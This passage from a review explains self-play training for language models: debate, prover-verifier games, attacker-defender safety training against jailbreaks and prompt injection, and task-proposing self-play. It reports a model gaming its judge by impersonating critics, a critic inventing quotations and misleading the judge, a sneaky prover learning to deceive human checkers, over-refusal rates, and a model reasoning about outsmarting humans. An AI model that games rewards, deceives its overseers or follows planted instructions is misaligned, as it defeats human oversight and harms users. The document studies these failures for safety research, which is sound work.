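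The trained model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the starting ones. Training also raised the consultants' success rate at persuading the judge from 36% to about half, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves.

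Arnesen and colleagues used two other forms of consultancy to find out which part of debate helps. These are the judge's accuracies, averaged over all stages of training:

| Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two separate consultants, judgements averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side, no replies to each other | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seeing both sides accounts for seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between a single consultant and a debate. Debates with one turn per debater, and therefore no replies, were as accurate as debates with two turns each. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that debaters help by refuting lies. Because each debater had an assigned answer, it also could not show whether self-play teaches a model to choose the true answer.

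### Debate as a defence against reward hacking

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind let the model choose its own answer in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult maths problems, with the model writing a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remainder. The judge stayed fixed throughout, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

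Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. After 30% of training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With Bob, this behaviour did not appear, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was also slightly higher with Bob, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

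Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain, because nobody can tell when to stop training in a field without known answers. But they trained the debaters at a quarter of the single player's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning may explain part of the delay before hacking. A single-player run at the lower rate would help separate the effect of debate from that of slower learning.

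Bob's behaviour was far from the honest equilibrium that Irving and colleagues had hoped for. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, he learned to attack them, because he received no reward when all the votes went to Alice. In the original proposal, both players can defend the same true answer, but a critic rewarded only for rejections has to mislead the judge whenever the solution is right.

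When the judge was weakened, Bob invented quotations. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and Alice more accurate, although her replies relied on capital letters and accusations. The extra turn made no difference with the standard judge.

Alice's and Bob's win rates against slightly earlier and later versions of each other showed no consistent trend after about 40% of training, and no clear sign of cycles. This suggests that training had settled, but the comparison covers only a few opponents. A stricter test would be to train a new critic against the final Alice, as researchers did with KataGo.

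Other results differ on how much the opponent needs to learn. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic. They also cite an experiment that selected the best of many samples instead of training the model, in which a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic through self-play added little. In a concurrent training experiment on easier maths problems, solutions became more accurate even as the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections.

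### Prover–verifier games

Prover–verifier games, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, train the judge as well as the players, so the players do not face a fixed target. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues applied these games to school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They wanted the solutions to be legible, meaning that a less capable reader could check them.

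One model plays two provers, each half the time. The helpful prover is trained to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, a smaller model. The sneaky prover is trained to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The reward depends on both the verifier's score and whether the solution is correct or incorrect as the role requires, so the sneaky prover cannot earn a high reward by solving the problem.

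In each training round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using an equal mix of solutions from both provers. The provers then train against the new verifier, and their solutions are used in the next round. The goal is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and that no sneaky prover can fool (soundness). Soundness here covers only sneaky provers from the same family of models, so a much stronger one might still fool the verifier.

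Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's, so the training also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving them.

A model trained only to give correct answers is more accurate than one also trained to write checkable solutions, but its solutions are harder to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by separating the two tasks. A solver finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it. A sneaky translator has the correct answer but writes an argument for a wrong one.

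The game is not zero-sum, because the helpful translator and the verifier share an objective, so it can have useless equilibria. If the verifier ignores the translators, they gain nothing by writing anything informative, and if they write nothing informative, the verifier loses nothing by ignoring them. The 2026 paper assumes that the verifier commits to its rule first and the translators respond. It proves that the players are then in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful to the solver and the verifier is complete and sound.

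This theorem describes the equilibrium but does not guarantee that training reaches it. Prompting models to play the two roles, without training them, offers even less assurance. *Trust but Verify* (2026) takes this approach and states that formal completeness and soundness do not carry over.

Prover–verifier training also needs correct answers to label the verifier's examples, whereas debate needs only a judge. Prover–verifier training is therefore directly useful where developers can already check the answers. For harder questions, they would have to rely on the prover continuing to write checkable solutions and on the verifier staying reliable without new labels.

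## Attacker–defender and task-setter–solver self-play, 2023–2026

The attacker in safety training closely resembles the sneaky prover. Developers look for flaws in a language model by red teaming, or trying to make the model misbehave before users do. A common attack is the jailbreak, a request worded to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. Developers usually collect jailbreaks, train the model to resist them, and start again when someone finds new ones. From 2023, some researchers treated this cycle as a game and trained the attacking and defending models together.

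### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. In the idealised game, the attacker writes a request $a$, the defender writes an answer $d$, and a reward model gives the pair a score $r(a,d)$. An unsafe answer scores −1, a plain refusal scores 0, and a safe and useful answer can score up to 1. The defender receives $r$ and the attacker receives $-r$, so the game is zero-sum:

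$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_A,\;d\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid a)}\big[r(a,d)\big].$$

At an equilibrium of this game, the defender answers every request safely. If some request drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender to a payoff of −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which gives a payoff of 0, so the strategies would not be an equilibrium.

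This proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each request, but a language model samples its answers. In that case, the proof guarantees only an average score of at least 0. For example, the model could give unsafe answers 20% of the time to a request that the equilibrium attacker never sends and still average 0.2, if its other answers score 0.5.

A useless defender can also satisfy the guarantee. If refusal is the best answer to at least one request, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker always sends that request and the defender refuses everything.

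"Every request" means every request that an attacker in the game could send. The theorem covers only attackers that follow Liu and colleagues' rules, which require them to use a set format and remain able to write harmless requests. In training, the attacker sends a single message, so the game does not include attacks that build up to a harmful request over a long conversation. "Safe" means safe according to the reward model, which can be wrong. The theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one.

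### Self-RedTeam in practice

To discourage blanket refusal, half of the training requests are harmless. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious. A classifier then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. With $h$ as the reward for harmlessness and $f$ as the reward for refusing at the right time, the main payoffs are:

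| Request | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $h+f$ | $-h-f$ |
| Harmful | Harmful help | $-h-f$ | $h+f$ |
| Harmless | Safe help | $h+f$ | $-h-f$ |
| Harmless | Refusal | $h-f$ | $f-h$ |

These payoffs sum to zero, but the full game is not zero-sum because the attacker also earns a bonus for preserving the original request's intent, and both players earn a bonus for correct formatting.

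Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The table shows their results on WildJailbreak, a benchmark with both jailbreaks and harmless requests that look harmful. The last model is a version of Llama that had already been modified to remove its tendency to refuse.

| Model | Jailbreaks that succeed, before | After | Harmless requests answered, before | After |
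|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% | 37.2% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 21.4% | 98.4% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1% | 24.0% | 99.2% | 80.6% |

Part of this improvement would have come from any safety training. When Liu and colleagues trained the 14B model on a fixed set of attacks instead, 50.5% of the jailbreaks succeeded, so self-play accounts for about 13 of the 37 points. The self-play model was also slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests than the model trained on fixed attacks, which answered 98.8% of them.

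Both kinds of training made the 14B model worse at ordinary conversation. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 36.9% to about 21% with self-play and 22.5% with fixed attacks. Adding supervised fine-tuning on the original model's answers, as in the results above, raised the self-play version's win rate to 38.1%.

Self-play had a clearer effect on the variety of attacks. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, as one might expect of a best response to a fixed opponent. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

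The trained models remain vulnerable to attackers outside the self-play game. One automated method that plans an attack over several messages succeeded against the three Qwen models in 76% to 88% of cases before training and in 62% to 80% after.

### Why the attacker's reward matters

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy, because an attacker that wins whenever the defender does badly can win by confusing it into writing gibberish. In the paper's method, AdvGame, the attacker wins only if the defender mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one or the reverse. The following table shows the difference for a harmful request, which the defender should deflect by offering safe, related information.

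| Defender's answer | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff, zero-sum | Attacker's payoff, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful help | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In AdvGame, the two payoffs sum to 1 in the first two rows and 0 in the third, so the game is not constant-sum.

Paulus and colleagues argue that this game, with a KL penalty for each player, has a unique equilibrium. Because the defender sees the request before answering, they find the defender's best answer to each request separately, then the attacker's best response to those answers. This method works if a request reveals its intent. If the same wording can come from both a harmful and a harmless original, the defender's best answer depends on how often the attacker uses that wording for each.

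AdvGame trains separate attacker and defender models, on the grounds that a model able to write attacks is itself unsafe. A judge compares pairs of outputs, and each model learns from the comparisons with a DPO loss. The outputs come from a moving average of each model's recent weights, which stands in for the blended policies of Nash-MD. The next table compares AdvGame with Self-RedTeam. The adaptive attack, PAIR, repeatedly rewords a request based on the model's answers.

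| | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% | 45.0% | 100.0% |
| with Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 37.2% | 98.4% |
| with AdvGame | 8.5% | 7.2% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 42.5% | 98.8% |
| with Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 23.7% | 72.8% |
| with AdvGame | 6.4% | 9.1% | 69.9% |

AdvGame resists attacks much better, but its Llama model refuses about 30% of harmless requests that look harmful. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests, the same model's answer rate rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, so the extent of over-refusal depends on the test. Paulus and colleagues also trained their own Llama version of Self-RedTeam, which answered only 72.8% of the harmless requests in their test. Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% for their version, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

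Training against a learning attacker contributed to AdvGame's success, but the judge's scoring method and the moving average mattered more. When Paulus and colleagues trained the Qwen attacker only to produce the right format, not to improve its attacks, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. It rose to 30.8% when the judge scored outputs one at a time, and to 49.5% when they removed the moving average.

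### GPT-Red

Both methods train one attacker against one defender. OpenAI instead trained GPT-Red, an attacking model it uses only internally, against a population of defenders, much as AlphaStar trained in a league. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one defender often failed against others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

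GPT-Red trains mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. It can test an attack on the defender and revise it before submitting the final version. The attacker earns a reward if the defender follows the planted instructions, and the defender earns one if it resists them and finishes its original task. If the defender resists the attack but fails at the task, both can end up without a reward, so this game is not zero-sum either.

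In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, which is evidence against cycling.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one difficult type of attack, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. It did less well on strong attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of its training, resisting between just over 50% and 89%.

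These are the company's own figures, and many of the attacks used in both training and testing came from GPT-Red. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, but not against GPT-5.6. A harder test would be to train a new attacker solely to beat GPT-5.6, as researchers did with KataGo.

### Models that set their own tasks

The attacker in these games also produces training material for the defender. Other researchers use the same arrangement to teach reasoning. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, tries to solve them.

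*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to short computer programs. The proposer writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The computer can check all three kinds of answer, so nobody has to supply problems or solutions.

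The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate $p$ over several attempts:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if } 0<p<1,\\ 0 & \text{if } p=0 \text{ or } p=1. \end{cases}$$

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is $p$. The best task for the proposer is one that the solver can solve but almost never does.

R-Zero (2025) gives the proposer a main reward of $1-2\,|p-\tfrac12|$, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. *SPICE* (2025) also aims for tasks at the edge of the solver's ability. The table shows the sum of the proposer's reward and the solver's average reward under each formula.

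| Solver's success rate | Absolute Zero: proposer | Absolute Zero: sum | R-Zero: proposer | R-Zero: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither game is constant-sum. In Absolute Zero, the two players' basic rewards add up to a constant except on impossible tasks, but the full reward also deducts 0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format. For tasks that the solver sometimes solves, the sum then becomes $0.5+0.5p$, where $p$ is the success rate. Under R-Zero's formula, both players gain when the success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.50, so their interests partly coincide.

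The minimax theorem therefore does not apply, and an equilibrium can be worthless. Suppose the proposer asks only yes-or-no questions that depend on a calculation too long for the solver. The solver can only guess, so it succeeds half the time and learns nothing. That success rate gives the proposer the highest possible reward, so neither player can gain by changing. Middling difficulty suggests that a task might be worth learning from, but doesn't guarantee it.

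*SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models on actual zero-sum games, such as Kuhn poker, where equilibrium has its usual meaning. But the training is meant to improve reasoning in general, and no theorem guarantees that a model that plays poker well will also do mathematics well. Kuhn poker is also a tiny game, whereas a model that writes its own programs can keep inventing new problems.

### Where Absolute Zero's gains come from

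Zhao and colleagues tested their models on standard coding and mathematics problems. Absolute Zero raised the average score of a code-specialised version of Qwen2.5 7B from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best rival trained on problems chosen by people. That rival, however, had started from the general version of Qwen. Absolute Zero raised the general version's score from 39.8% to 46.8%, 1.8 points below the rival and about equal to the 46.7% of Qwen's own instruction-tuned model.

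The proposer's reward contributed little to the gain. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but only prompted the proposer, the general model still reached 45.4%, a gain of 5.6 points instead of seven.

Prompting the proposer for variety mattered more. It normally sees some of its earlier tasks and is told to write something different. With a fixed prompt instead, the average score fell to 43.8%, and the mathematics score fell by about five points. This fits the concern that a proposer can earn rewards from a narrow range of tasks, although the experiment did not measure variety directly.

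Larger code-specialised models gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. On tasks like those in training, the smallest stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the other two continued to improve. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-chosen problems.

### Wrong answers and worrying reasoning

Absolute Zero uses a computer to check its answers, but most questions can't be checked this way. R-Zero instead treats the solver's most common answer as correct. This works if the solver's mistakes are scattered, but fails if it makes the same mistake in many attempts.

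Suppose the solver gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60%. In a vote among nine attempts, the wrong answer wins 73% of the time, and training then makes that answer more common. The proposer also earns a high reward for such a question, because the attempts are nearly evenly split. This reward steers the proposer towards questions where the vote is least reliable.

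In *SPICE*, one role, the Challenger, reads a document and writes a question based on it, and the other, the Reasoner, answers it. The document supplies information from outside the model, so the answer does not depend on a vote, though the document or the question can still contain errors. The paper reports average gains of 8.9% on mathematics and 9.8% on general reasoning across several families of models, and more limited benefits for self-play without documents.

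*Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search engine as its outside source of information. It trains a proposer to write questions that require several searches and a solver to answer them. As the solver improves, the proposer receives less reward for simple questions, which pushes it towards harder ones. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role.

Even a perfect check on answers does not check the reasoning behind them. While training Llama 3.1 8B with Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues saw it write that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and reported several instances of worrying reasoning. A strange passage is weak evidence that a model has such a goal, but the rewards depend only on the tasks, the answers and their format, so they do not discourage such passages.
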